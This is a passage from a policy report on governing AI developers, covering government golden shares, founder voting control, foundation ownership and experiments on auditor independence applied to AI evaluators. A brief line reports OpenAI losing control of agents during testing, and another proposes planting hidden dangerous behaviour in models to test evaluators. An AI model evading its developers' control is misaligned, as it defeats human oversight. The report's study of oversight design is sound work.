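| Vetoes | Moving headquarters or jobs abroad, cutting promised investment, closing certain plants and other listed decisions | None |
| Votes | No general vote | With Intel's board, apart from limited exceptions |

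A stake like the one in Intel would be little use for overseeing safety, because it gives the government a reason to want a higher share price but no right to inspect the company or stop anything it does. If the government held 9.9% of a developer worth $1.5 trillion, a safety decision that lowered the share price by 1% would cost it almost $1.5 billion. The golden share, by contrast, gives the government power over particular decisions and no financial reason to favour profit.

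Some proposals for AI developers resemble the golden share. In 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed an outside supervisor who could halt a short list of actions. McDonnell and Rozenshtein had earlier suggested that the government appoint one or a few directors, which would let it observe the board without giving it a majority. Federal policy has gone in another direction. Tom's Hardware reports that President Trump had technology executives promise to "self-police" AI development.

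The federal government obtained its rights at US Steel because Nippon needed permission to buy the company, much as California and Delaware obtained theirs at OpenAI because OpenAI needed to restructure. A developer that needs nothing from the government would have little reason to give it a veto, so Congress would probably have to require one.

The main objection is that officials may use these powers for purposes other than safety. In an early example, US Steel planned in September 2025 to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the workers. It reversed the plan after the commerce secretary warned its chief executive that the president would use the golden share to block it. The intervention may have helped the town, but it was about jobs at a plant, and the government had justified its role in the takeover on grounds of national security. While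 Trump is president, he or someone he chooses exercises the vetoes. A president with a similar veto over AI models could demand favourable political answers or help with surveillance in return for approving a release.

The European Court of Justice dealt with this problem in 2002, when it struck down France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine because the government could refuse consent without precise, objective criteria. On the same day it upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies, because Belgium could oppose only certain decisions on energy supply, had to act within strict time limits and had to give reasons that a court could review. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who can dismiss the supervisor, and that question applies to the supervisor's independence from the president as well as from the developer.

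Precise criteria make a veto harder to abuse, but they leave out dangers that nobody foresaw. A law could instead allow a veto on broad grounds but limit how long it lasts. For example, an independent agency could delay any release for 30 days if it published its reasons, and would need a judge's approval to delay it longer. This would limit the damage from a politically motivated delay, while giving the agency a month to find evidence of a danger that its rules did not cover.

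## Statistical studies: founder-controlled, foundation-owned and acquired companies

Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet, and Elon Musk at SpaceX hold far more of the votes than of the shares. All three companies train frontier AI models. Hundreds of other American companies have had similar arrangements, and economists have compared them with companies where each share carries one vote. Researchers have also studied foundation-owned companies, which resemble OpenAI, and companies whose control passed to new owners.

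### Who controls Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Meta's Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. According to Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), Zuckerberg held only about 13.5% of the company's shares on 1 April 2026 but 60.8% of the votes, because he owned 99.8% of Class B. He is also Meta's chairman and chief executive, and his voting majority means other shareholders can't replace him unless he agrees.

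If one person holds all the ten-vote shares, and these make up a fraction *f* of the company's shares, that person's proportion of the votes is

10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*) = 10*f* / (1 + 9*f*).

This exceeds one half whenever *f* is above 1/11 (about 9.1%). Zuckerberg could therefore sell almost a third of his stake and still choose the whole board, assuming the shares he sold became one-vote shares.

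Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control its parent company, Alphabet, but neither has a majority of the votes alone. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists Page with 27.4% of the votes and Brin with 25.3% in April 2026, or 52.7% together. They own about 11% of the voting shares and a smaller part of the whole company, because Alphabet also has non-voting shares. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has less than 1% of the votes, so he can lose his job if the founders turn against him. The founders' Class B shares convert to one-vote shares when sold, so a buyer of their stakes would not get control.

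Musk's AI company, xAI, has been part of SpaceX since a merger in February 2026. SpaceX offered shares to the public in June. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts Musk's voting power after the offering at about 82%. Holders of Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, elect a majority of the directors, and all shareholders vote together on the rest.

Fortune (2026) reports that only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as SpaceX's chief executive, chairman or director. In a letter objecting to the structure, investors pointed out that he would have to vote against himself to be removed. At most companies, the board can dismiss the chief executive. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so Delaware's rules on removing directors and inspecting records don't apply to it.

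| Developer | Controlling holder | Votes | Shares owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg | 60.8% | About 13.5% |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin together | 52.7% | Less than 12% |
| SpaceX | Musk | About 82% | 42%, according to the investors' letter before the offering |
| Microsoft | None | One per share | Widely spread |

Microsoft has a single class of common stock, and no shareholder owns close to a majority. If its shareholders agreed, they could replace the whole board at one annual meeting. Anthropic's co-founders hold 50.1% of general votes with about 9% of the shares, so their position looks more like that of Alphabet's founders than that of Microsoft's shareholders.

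### Votes without a matching stake

Economists call the gap between a person's share of the votes and their share of the profits a *wedge*. Suppose Zuckerberg had Meta spend $1 billion on something that only he valued. As a shareholder he would bear about $135 million of the cost, and the other shareholders would bear $865 million without being able to stop him. If he instead delayed a model to protect the public, and the delay cost shareholders $1 billion, he would again lose only about $135 million. A wedge therefore makes it cheaper for a founder to follow their own wishes, whether selfish or public-spirited.

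In *Extreme Governance*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) compiled a nearly complete list of American companies with two classes of shares between 1995 and 2002, about 6% of all listed companies. They measured each company's value by Tobin's Q, its market value divided by the approximate cost of replacing its assets. They could estimate the separate effects of insiders' votes and insiders' equity because the two varied separately in this sample. Companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the equity, and less when insiders held more of the votes.

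This could be true even if votes did not reduce a company's value, because founders of weaker companies might be keener to keep control. Gompers and colleagues therefore looked for facts that predict a two-class share structure but shouldn't affect value directly. One was whether the company bore a person's name when it listed, since founders who name companies after themselves probably want to keep them. This method's estimates were similar in size but less precise, so chance is harder to rule out. The method also assumes that companies named after people don't differ in other ways that affect their value, which is doubtful for family businesses.

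*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) used the same list of companies to examine how the value might be lost. As the wedge widened, chief executives earned more and made more acquisitions that reduced shareholders' wealth. Each dollar of cash the company held was worth less to outside shareholders, apparently because they expected managers to waste some of it. Capital spending also added less to the company's value.

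The finding on pay doesn't fit Meta well, because Zuckerberg's salary is $1 a year and he receives no bonus or share awards. Meta did spend about $25 million on him in 2025, mostly for security. The findings on acquisitions and capital spending are more relevant to companies that buy AI start-ups and build data centres.

The public mainly needs to know whether founders use their freedom to be more careful than investors would like. Overpaying for acquisitions doesn't suggest that they do. But both studies measure effects on shareholders, so a founder who gave up profits to prevent harm would lower the company's measured value and look like a bad manager. The studies are better evidence that a wedge weakens accountability to investors than that it endangers anyone else.

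The studies also cover milder cases. Insiders in Gompers and colleagues' sample held on average roughly 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity, a gap of 20 percentage points. At Meta the gap is about 47 points, and the effect may not grow in proportion.

### How the effect changes with age

Founder control may help a company when it is young but hurt it later. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, covers American companies that listed from 1980 onwards and compares those with two classes of shares to similar companies with one. The dual-class companies were worth more at first, but the premium tended to disappear within six to nine years of listing. The gap between founders' share of the votes and their share of the equity also tended to widen over time, as founders sold equity and kept their votes.

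Investors may pay more for founder-controlled companies at listing because the founders have talents that are hard to replace. Or it may be that only founders of exceptionally promising companies can persuade investors to accept few votes, in which case the early premium reflects the companies' prospects rather than their voting structure. The later decline is harder to explain this way, although exceptional companies often become more ordinary with age, whoever controls them.

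Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, presented related evidence in a 2018 speech. His staff compared companies with two classes of shares whose founders had permanent control with others whose charters ended the arrangement after a fixed period. Seven or more years after listing, the companies with permanent control traded at a significant discount to the others. But founders who accept an expiry date may differ from those who refuse one, such as in their willingness to listen to investors.

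Google listed in 2004 and Facebook, now Meta, in 2012, so both are well past the age at which the average premium disappears. Both have still earned their shareholders very large returns, so the average is a poor guide to any single company. SpaceX is 24 years old but has only just listed, and it is unclear whether the years since founding or the years since listing matter.

An expiry date on founders' extra votes would also let ordinary shareholders choose the directors, and those shareholders may be less cautious than the founder. Lawmakers who required such a date would therefore need to specify who else could protect the public afterwards.

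### The dispute over staggered boards

A staggered board protects directors without giving anyone extra votes, because shareholders need at least two annual elections to replace a majority. Economists have argued for two decades about whether this harms investors.

*The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (Bebchuk and Cohen, 2005) compared large American companies between 1995 and 2002. Those with staggered boards had lower values relative to their assets, even after allowing for size, profitability and other takeover defences. The difference was larger when the staggered board was in the charter, which shareholders can't amend alone, than when it was in the bylaws, which they usually can. This suggests that the protection itself lowers value, although struggling companies might have been more likely to put staggered boards in their charters.

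A later lawsuit provided a better test. In October 2010 the Delaware Court of Chancery let shareholders of Airgas, an industrial gas company facing a hostile bid, bring forward an annual meeting and so shorten directors' terms. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision the next month. Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang used the two rulings as a natural experiment, because they changed the strength of staggered boards at many companies uninvolved in the case. Share price movements were consistent with investors believing that staggered boards reduced company value. But those movements reflect what investors expected in the few days around each ruling, and their expectations may have been wrong.

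*Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2017) reached a different conclusion by following the same companies from 1978 to 2015. Bebchuk and Cohen had mainly compared companies that had staggered boards with others that didn't. Cremers and colleagues compared each company's value before and after it adopted or dropped a staggered board, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies. They found no evidence that staggered boards lowered value on average. Value rose after adoption at companies that did a lot of research, or that depended on long relationships with employees, customers or suppliers.

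Their explanation is that people commit to a long project more readily when a sudden takeover can't cancel it. That could apply to AI research, which needs years of investment. But companies choose when to change their boards. A company that expects a breakthrough might adopt a staggered board to keep bidders away, and its value would then rise even if the board had no effect.

*Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (Amihud, Schmid and Solomon, 2018) reanalysed the evidence and concluded that staggered boards have no significant effect on company value. If so, the effect probably varies between companies and is small on average. This gives little support to claims that AI developers must have annual board elections, or must avoid them, to be well run.

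None of these studies counted accidents, injuries or pollution. A staggered board delays the removal of all directors, including any who are ignoring a dangerous model, so its effect on the public depends mostly on who is trying to remove the directors and why.

### Companies that foundations own

Denmark offers the best evidence on companies owned by nonprofits. According to figures cited in Hwang and Lund's *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, about 1,400 Danish foundations own businesses. Their companies account for 5% to 10% of Danish economic activity, about half of the country's research and development, and more than 70% of its stock market's value. A few very large companies, such as Novo Nordisk and Maersk, make up much of that market value.

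*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish foundation-owned companies with others. The foundations kept their stakes longer than other owners, and their companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. Advocates of foundation ownership often quote a figure from this research that such companies are about six times as likely as others to last 40 years.

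Foundation ownership may not have caused all of this difference. Founders usually give foundations companies that have already succeeded, so these companies start with better prospects than most. Low borrowing also helps a company survive a bad year, and any owner could choose to borrow less.

The lower risk is financial, which only partly reassures people who want cautious AI developers. A company with little debt may still sell a dangerous product, and its healthy finances might even help it do so for longer. OpenAI and Anthropic also need far more outside capital than a typical Danish brewer, so they can't easily copy the low borrowing and slow growth that come with foundation ownership in Denmark.

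Low turnover among managers may mean that a foundation is giving good managers time to finish long projects, or that it is failing to notice bad ones. If foundations often kept bad managers, their companies should perform worse than others, but research by Thomsen and Hansmann found that they perform about as well. That makes widespread neglect unlikely, although it doesn't show that foundations would notice a problem that didn't reduce profits.

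Foundations do sometimes act decisively. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk's share price fell sharply, its chief executive left, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation then replaced the chairman and six other directors. The foundation holds about 77% of the votes, so no other investor could prevent this. But the foundation was responding to commercial trouble, which any foundation that depends on dividends has an obvious reason to notice.

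In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2021) measured how much distance foundations kept from the companies they owned, for example by having different people on the two boards. Companies whose foundations kept more distance performed better on average. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance makes a foundation's directors behave more like outside owners, who judge managers by results.

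This is awkward for OpenAI, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The evidence is only a correlation, and successful companies may adopt more formal arrangements, such as separate boards, as they grow. Even so, if a separate board helps a foundation judge profits, which anyone can read in the accounts, it should help more in judging safety, because the company's directors may have convinced themselves that a model is safe.

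Danish foundations also have a supervisor, the Danish Business Authority, which can remove directors who neglect their duties. Even a board that chooses its own successors is therefore subject to some outside control. Hwang and Lund note that American attorneys general generally lack the resources and incentives to supervise nonprofits closely. The attorneys general of California and Delaware gave OpenAI much more attention, but few foundations own such a prominent company.

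### What happens when a foundation refuses to sell

A foundation's refusal to sell can be expensive. In 2002 the trust that controls the American confectioner Hershey, and supports a school for poor children, announced that it might sell its stake to diversify its investments. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale because it might hurt the town of Hershey, and the trust dropped the plan.

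In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, Klick and Sitkoff (2008) studied the Hershey Company's share price in 2002, when the charitable trust that controlled the company proposed selling its stake, then abandoned the sale after Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop it. After adjusting for movements in the wider market, they estimated that the announcement raised the share price by more than 25% and the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%. They calculated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion and argued that it left society worse off.

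Their estimate is good evidence that investors expected a new owner to make more money from Hershey, but it doesn't show how. The share price would have risen whether the buyer created wealth by running the factories better or profited partly at the expense of workers and the town by closing the factories in Hershey. Klick and Sitkoff's conclusion about society therefore depends on the town's losses being small compared with the investors' gains.

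If the OpenAI Foundation ever proposes to give up control, local jobs or an election may also influence how California's attorney general responds.

### Why companies may do well without shareholders in control

Hansmann explained nonprofits as a way to reassure customers who can't judge what they are buying. Hwang and Lund object that this can't explain Carlsberg, IKEA or Rolex, because anyone can judge a beer or a chair. It also no longer fully explains nonprofit universities, since applicants can now consult detailed rankings.

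They propose that a company's purpose can serve some of the functions that shareholders normally serve. A purpose that people believe in gives managers a direction, so they rely less on an owner for one. It motivates employees, who may work hard with less supervision. It also gives employees, customers and others a standard by which to criticise the company. And a company without powerful shareholders does not have to spend resources satisfying them or risk being redirected by them.

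This works only if people believe the purpose is sincere. Hwang and Lund argue that a company shows sincerity by giving up profits, which a nonprofit does by law. They therefore oppose requiring every company to adopt a purpose, since a compulsory purpose wouldn't show sincerity. They think companies with super-voting shares could also benefit from a strong purpose, because it might restrain founders whom shareholders can't remove.

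Hwang and Lund begin their essay with Anthropic, but the theory only partly fits AI developers. OpenAI's employees acted as enforcers when they pressed for Sam Altman's return, but the directors who had dismissed him also claimed to be serving the mission. When a purpose is as broad as benefiting humanity, managers and staff can sincerely disagree about what it requires, and the theory gives no way to decide who is right. A purpose such as "withdraw any model that helps a novice make a biological weapon" would give critics a clearer standard.

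Hwang and Lund cite *Control Without Ownership* by Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025) as evidence that nonprofits can succeed. The paper found that 0.9% of American for-profit hospitals close each year, and that the rate for nonprofit hospitals is 0.7 percentage points lower, or about 0.2%. At those rates, about 30% of the for-profit hospitals would close over 40 years, compared with 8% of the nonprofits. For-profit hospitals are especially likely to close after poor financial results. A nonprofit hospital that stays open at a loss may be serving patients who have nowhere else to go, or it may be wasting money that another hospital could use better, and the closure rate doesn't show which. Hwang and Lund say that success is difficult to quantify and that much of the evidence is anecdotal.

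The Yale Journal on Regulation's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* helps show which of this evidence applies to AI. It distinguishes companies that a nonprofit controls for income from those it controls to influence what they do. In the first case, the nonprofit wants steady dividends to fund something else, as the Carlsberg Foundation uses beer profits to fund scientific research. In the second, the business itself is supposed to carry out the mission, and the main danger is outside investors who want higher profits.

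The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI to make AI safe and beneficial, but it also expects OpenAI's shares to pay for its grants. The good financial results in Denmark come largely from foundations whose charitable work benefits when their companies make more money. These results show that such foundations can look after a profitable business. They provide much less evidence on whether a foundation will make its company give up profits, because most of these foundations rarely need to.

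### Nursing homes after a sale

Research on American nursing homes examines not only profits but also what happens to the people a company serves. Private equity funds buy companies, often with borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them at a profit within several years, which gives them stronger financial incentives than most owners have. Patients are often too ill to compare nursing homes or leave a bad one, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays for many short stays.

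Gupta, Howell, Yannelis and colleagues (2024) used Medicare records of individual patients to study these purchases in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*. Homes admitted healthier patients after private equity funds bought them, so a simple comparison of death rates would have been misleading and could have hidden a decline in care.

To deal with this, Gupta and colleagues compared each patient's distance from the nearest nursing home owned by private equity with their distance from the nearest other nursing home. People tend to choose a home nearby, so if living close to a private-equity home is otherwise unrelated to a patient's health, distance divides patients between the two kinds of home almost at random. They also compared each nursing home before and after its sale, so lasting differences between homes couldn't explain the result.

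A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the method uses distance to estimate the effect. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 patients who live near a private-equity home go there, compared with 100 of every 1,000 who live farther away. Suppose also that the nearby group has three more deaths per 1,000. Distance changed the choice of 200 people, so the three extra deaths must have occurred among them. The estimated effect is 3/200, or a 1.5 percentage point increase in the risk of death.

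Gupta and colleagues used this method to estimate that going to a nursing home owned by private equity raised short-term mortality by 11%. A death rate of 15%, for example, would rise to about 16.7%. They also found fewer nursing staff, declines in patients' well-being and poorer compliance with care standards, which make the higher mortality more plausible.

The estimate applies to patients whose choice of home depended on distance. Patients whose families would have chosen the same home regardless of distance might have fared better or worse. The estimate would also be wrong if private equity funds tended to buy homes in areas where patients' health was about to deteriorate. Huang and Bowblis (2019), however, used a similar method for long-stay residents in Ohio in *Private Equity Ownership and Nursing Home Quality* and found no significant decline in the quality of care. Both results could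 be correct, because long-stay residents have different needs and the sample covered one state.

Hart and Zingales' theory of takeovers predicts that a buyer who cares only about money can profit by dropping safeguards that the previous owner kept. The nursing-home results fit that prediction, but they don't test the part of the theory about sellers who feel no responsibility for the outcome. Many American nursing homes were already run for profit before private equity funds bought them, so those sales replaced one profit-seeking owner with another that had stronger incentives. This suggests that a buyer's debts and the date by which it hopes to sell may matter as much as whether it is a business.

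The nursing-home evidence is the closest here to the sale of an AI developer, because it measures harm to people rather than effects on share prices. But these people are patients, who are the company's customers. Their families can complain, inspectors visit the homes, and a home with a terrible reputation may lose business. Strangers injured by an AI model have fewer of these protections, so a sale could affect them more. On the other hand, understaffing a nursing home saves money every day, while a developer that dropped its safeguards might save little and risk losses large enough to ruin it.

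### Disasters too rare to count

Critics of AI developers worry most about disasters that have never happened, and ordinary statistics are poor at measuring those. Suppose *n* company-years pass without a disaster. The highest annual risk *p* that is still consistent with this record at the usual 95% confidence level is the one that satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or approximately *p* = 3/*n*.

If Denmark's 1,400 foundations each owned one company and none caused a disaster in ten years, that would be 14,000 company-years. The record would still be consistent with a risk of 3/14,000, or about 0.02% a year. That would be reassuring for most businesses, but if a disaster did $2 trillion of damage, the size used in an earlier example, the expected loss would be more than $400 million a year per company.

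The record of AI developers is far shorter. Five developers operating for five years provide 25 company-years, so even a record with no disasters would be consistent with an annual risk of about 12% per company. Splitting the five by type of owner would leave too few to compare. Data on the Danish companies can't fill the gap, because a business such as a brewery can't cause a $2 trillion disaster, however badly its owner behaves.

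Researchers could learn more from smaller failures that happen often, such as OpenAI's repeated loss of control over agents during testing. If every developer had to count such events the same way and someone independent checked the counts, researchers could compare developers with different owners long before any of them caused a disaster.

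## Experiments: who should appoint and pay the auditor

Most companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. Economists have studied what happens when someone else chooses or pays the auditor, using evidence from factories, town councils, bond ratings and laboratory games.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. As safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the state's pollution regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

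*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all still thought the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors probably didn't take all the readings.

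Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on an experiment covering all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They chose 233 plants at random for a new scheme in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new scheme made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
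- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old scheme, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in the two groups.

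Under the old scheme, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of plants just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the engineers put 19% there. The auditors seem to have invented figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

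The new scheme cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particle limit, but the engineers found only 14% there. Several audit firms worked under both schemes at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new scheme, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme. A few extremely dirty plants under the old scheme account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

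The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity less than 10% of the time when the plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but more than 70% of the time when the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. Honest audits therefore gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to clean up.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the scheme cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They measured its effects for only two years, and they warn that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

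### Separating choice, payment and checking

The experiment can't show which of the four changes made auditors more honest, because every plant in the new scheme got all four. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the plants into 16 (2⁴) groups of about 30, too small for reliable estimates.

The changes may also depend on each other. If a fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses the auditor, the plant can look for a lenient one. A randomly assigned auditor can take a bribe with little risk if nobody repeats the readings.

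Some evidence suggests that checking and rewarding accuracy mattered. Reported pollution at plants in the new scheme rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, when pay for accuracy began. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else might have changed at the same time. Audit firms whose readings the engineers had recently repeated also became more accurate at plants under the old scheme, perhaps because they realised the engineers might check there too.

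*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, by Pensamiento and Valdés, reports a laboratory experiment that separates choosing the auditor from paying the auditor. Participants, mostly about 20 years old, played companies and auditors. The auditor saw imperfect evidence about whether a company treated its workers and community responsibly, and then reported it as good or bad. In one group the company chose and paid the auditor, in another it only paid, and in a third it did neither.

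| Auditors who reported the company as good | Company chose and paid | Company only paid | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 74% | 60% | 64% |
| Second study | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| Second study, when the evidence suggested a bad company | 42% | 20% | 21% |

Auditors whom the company both chose and paid were more lenient, especially when the evidence was bad, but those it only paid were no more lenient than those it didn't pay. In the second study, the overall differences were small enough to be due to chance, but the difference when the evidence was worst was not.

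Auditors had a strong financial reason to please companies in the first study. An auditor whom a company picked first saved 50 tokens, while a false report carried only a 5% chance of a 25-token penalty. Suppose every other auditor always gave favourable reports. An auditor who was sure that a company was bad could then expect to gain

0.5 × 50 − 0.05 × 25 = 23.75 tokens

by calling it good. The penalty would have to be 20 times larger to cancel the gain. The second study halved the benefit of being picked first, which may be why auditors were more willing to report bad companies.

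The companies did reward leniency. Pensamiento and Valdés report that auditors who had given favourable reports more than 80% of the time were picked first in 65% of cases, compared with 34% to 42% for the others. The auditors seem to have wanted to return a favour, even though they knew the evidence was bad. They didn't persuade themselves that the companies that chose them were better.

Payment may matter more in real audits than in this game, where the company had to pay a fixed fee. A company that can refuse to renew an auditor's contract has some control over who audits it, even if someone else first appointed the auditor.

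*Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* reports some similar evidence from professionals. In an experiment with 81 Chinese auditors, independence improved when the regulator designated the auditor. The experiment used a survey, however, and auditors may behave differently when a real client is at stake.

### Random auditors for Italian towns

Italy changed how towns got their auditors without adding Gujarat's repeat measurements or accuracy pay. Town councils used to choose their own auditors, but a 2011 law replaced this with a random draw from a regional list. The draws began in December 2012, and each town switched when its auditor's three-year term ended, so researchers could compare towns that had switched with those still waiting. The law cut the reappointment rate from about 57% to 0.3%.

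Two studies of this reform found conflicting effects on town finances. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, largely because they raised more tax. The improvement was greatest where auditors had been most at risk of being influenced by the town. Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors’ Conflict of Interest*, found that reported surpluses fell and more towns showed signs of financial distress. They think the new auditors exposed problems that the old ones had hidden.

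Barone and colleagues also looked for invented figures using Benford's law, which says that in many naturally occurring sets of numbers, about 30% start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. People rarely reproduce this pattern when they make numbers up. After the reform, towns' accounts moved closer to the pattern in central and southern Italy, but not in the country as a whole.

Both studies conclude that independent auditors helped, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they report opposite results for surpluses. A town's accounts reflect both how it manages its money and how honestly it reports its finances. Nobody repeated the audits, as the engineers did in Gujarat, to tell the two apart.

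Vannutelli also found that the reform worked better when the new auditors had more expertise. She suggests that random selection may involve a trade-off, because an auditor with no ties to a town may be less biased but know less.

### When bond issuers started paying for ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard and Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Because the bonds were the same, changes in the bonds or the economy that affected both agencies equally can't explain a difference between their ratings.

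S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's before it began charging issuers, and afterwards the gap disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. The higher ratings lowered issuers' interest rates by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This pattern would be expected if S&P was trying to please its new customers.

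But higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* found that agencies paid by issuers came to predict defaults more accurately and earlier than those paid by investors. Issuers may share more private information with an agency they have hired. If so, some of S&P's lower ratings before 1974 were too pessimistic.

Charging investors for ratings doesn't remove conflicts of interest either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Some investors want high yields but face rules that make it expensive to hold bonds with poor ratings, so they also benefit from generous ratings.

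A rating agency's shareholders can be another source of bias. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P to companies in which Moody's two largest shareholders had important investments. An AI evaluator could have a similar conflict if its investors also owned shares in the developer, even if a regulator appointed it and a public fund paid it.

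### What carries over to AI

The engineers in Gujarat could use the same methods as the auditors at the same outlet and compare the results with a fixed legal limit. By contrast, there is no agreed test for whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon, and results depend on the instructions, tools and time that testers give the model.

Two honest testers can therefore disagree. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, a tester who makes 20 attempts has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of seeing no successes. With 50 attempts, the chance falls to about 0.5%. But more attempts don't help a tester who hasn't found the method that makes the model succeed.

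Paying testers to agree with each other could therefore do harm. They might all run the same easy tests, and a tester who discovered a new danger would look inaccurate. Repeat checks are better suited to questions with definite answers, such as whether a safeguard was on during a test or how many incidents appear in the company's logs.

For less definite claims, a regulator could check the testers themselves. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which a supervisor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI regulator could give testers a model with a hidden dangerous behaviour and see who finds it. This would work only if the hidden behaviour resembled real dangers and testers couldn't tell which models were part of the check.

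Random assignment is harder for AI because there are few qualified testers. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year. A draw from a handful of AI evaluators might assign a cyberattack specialist to test for biological risks, so a regulator would need to draw only among evaluators with the relevant expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need time to learn about a client, as AI auditors probably would.

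Letting developers choose their auditors is also more dangerous in a small market. An evaluator with five possible clients loses a fifth of its market if one drops it, whereas an auditor in Gujarat had hundreds of other plants to approach.

Developers could also hire several evaluators and publish only the most favorable report. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* found that bond issuers do something similar, especially with complex bonds that are hard to rate, and often delay bad ratings until after the sale. Investors partly protect themselves by demanding higher yields from bonds with suspiciously good ratings. People whom a model might injure can't protect themselves this way, so before releasing a model, developers should have to disclose every evaluation they commissioned.

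### Which features the evidence supports

The best-supported change is to stop the audited company from choosing its auditor. This was part of the successful package in Gujarat, and in the laboratory experiment auditors were more lenient when the client chose them, but not when the client only paid them. The Italian evidence adds a little support. Bias from wanting to please a client doesn't depend on the subject of the audit, so the finding probably applies to AI, although nobody has tested how large the effect would be.

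Good evidence also supports repeat checks, but only as part of a package of measures and only where a second inspector can measure the same thing. An AI regulator could adopt them now for logs and safeguards but would have to develop them for dangerous capabilities.

The evidence for a common fund is weaker. If a public body chooses the evaluator and sets the fee, whether the developer pays may matter little. A fund is still a sensible precaution, because it prevents a developer from delaying payment or offering extra work in return for a good report. The fee should at least cover the cost of thorough testing, since an evaluator who loses money on every test has a reason to skip some.

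Accuracy bonuses have the least support for use in AI audits. The evidence for them from Gujarat isn't experimental, and a bonus requires a reliable measure of accuracy, which doesn't yet exist for most dangerous capabilities.

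## Audits at AI developers: what outsiders have seen, and what the law requires

AI developers still choose their own outside evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts worry this weakens the evaluators' independence, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

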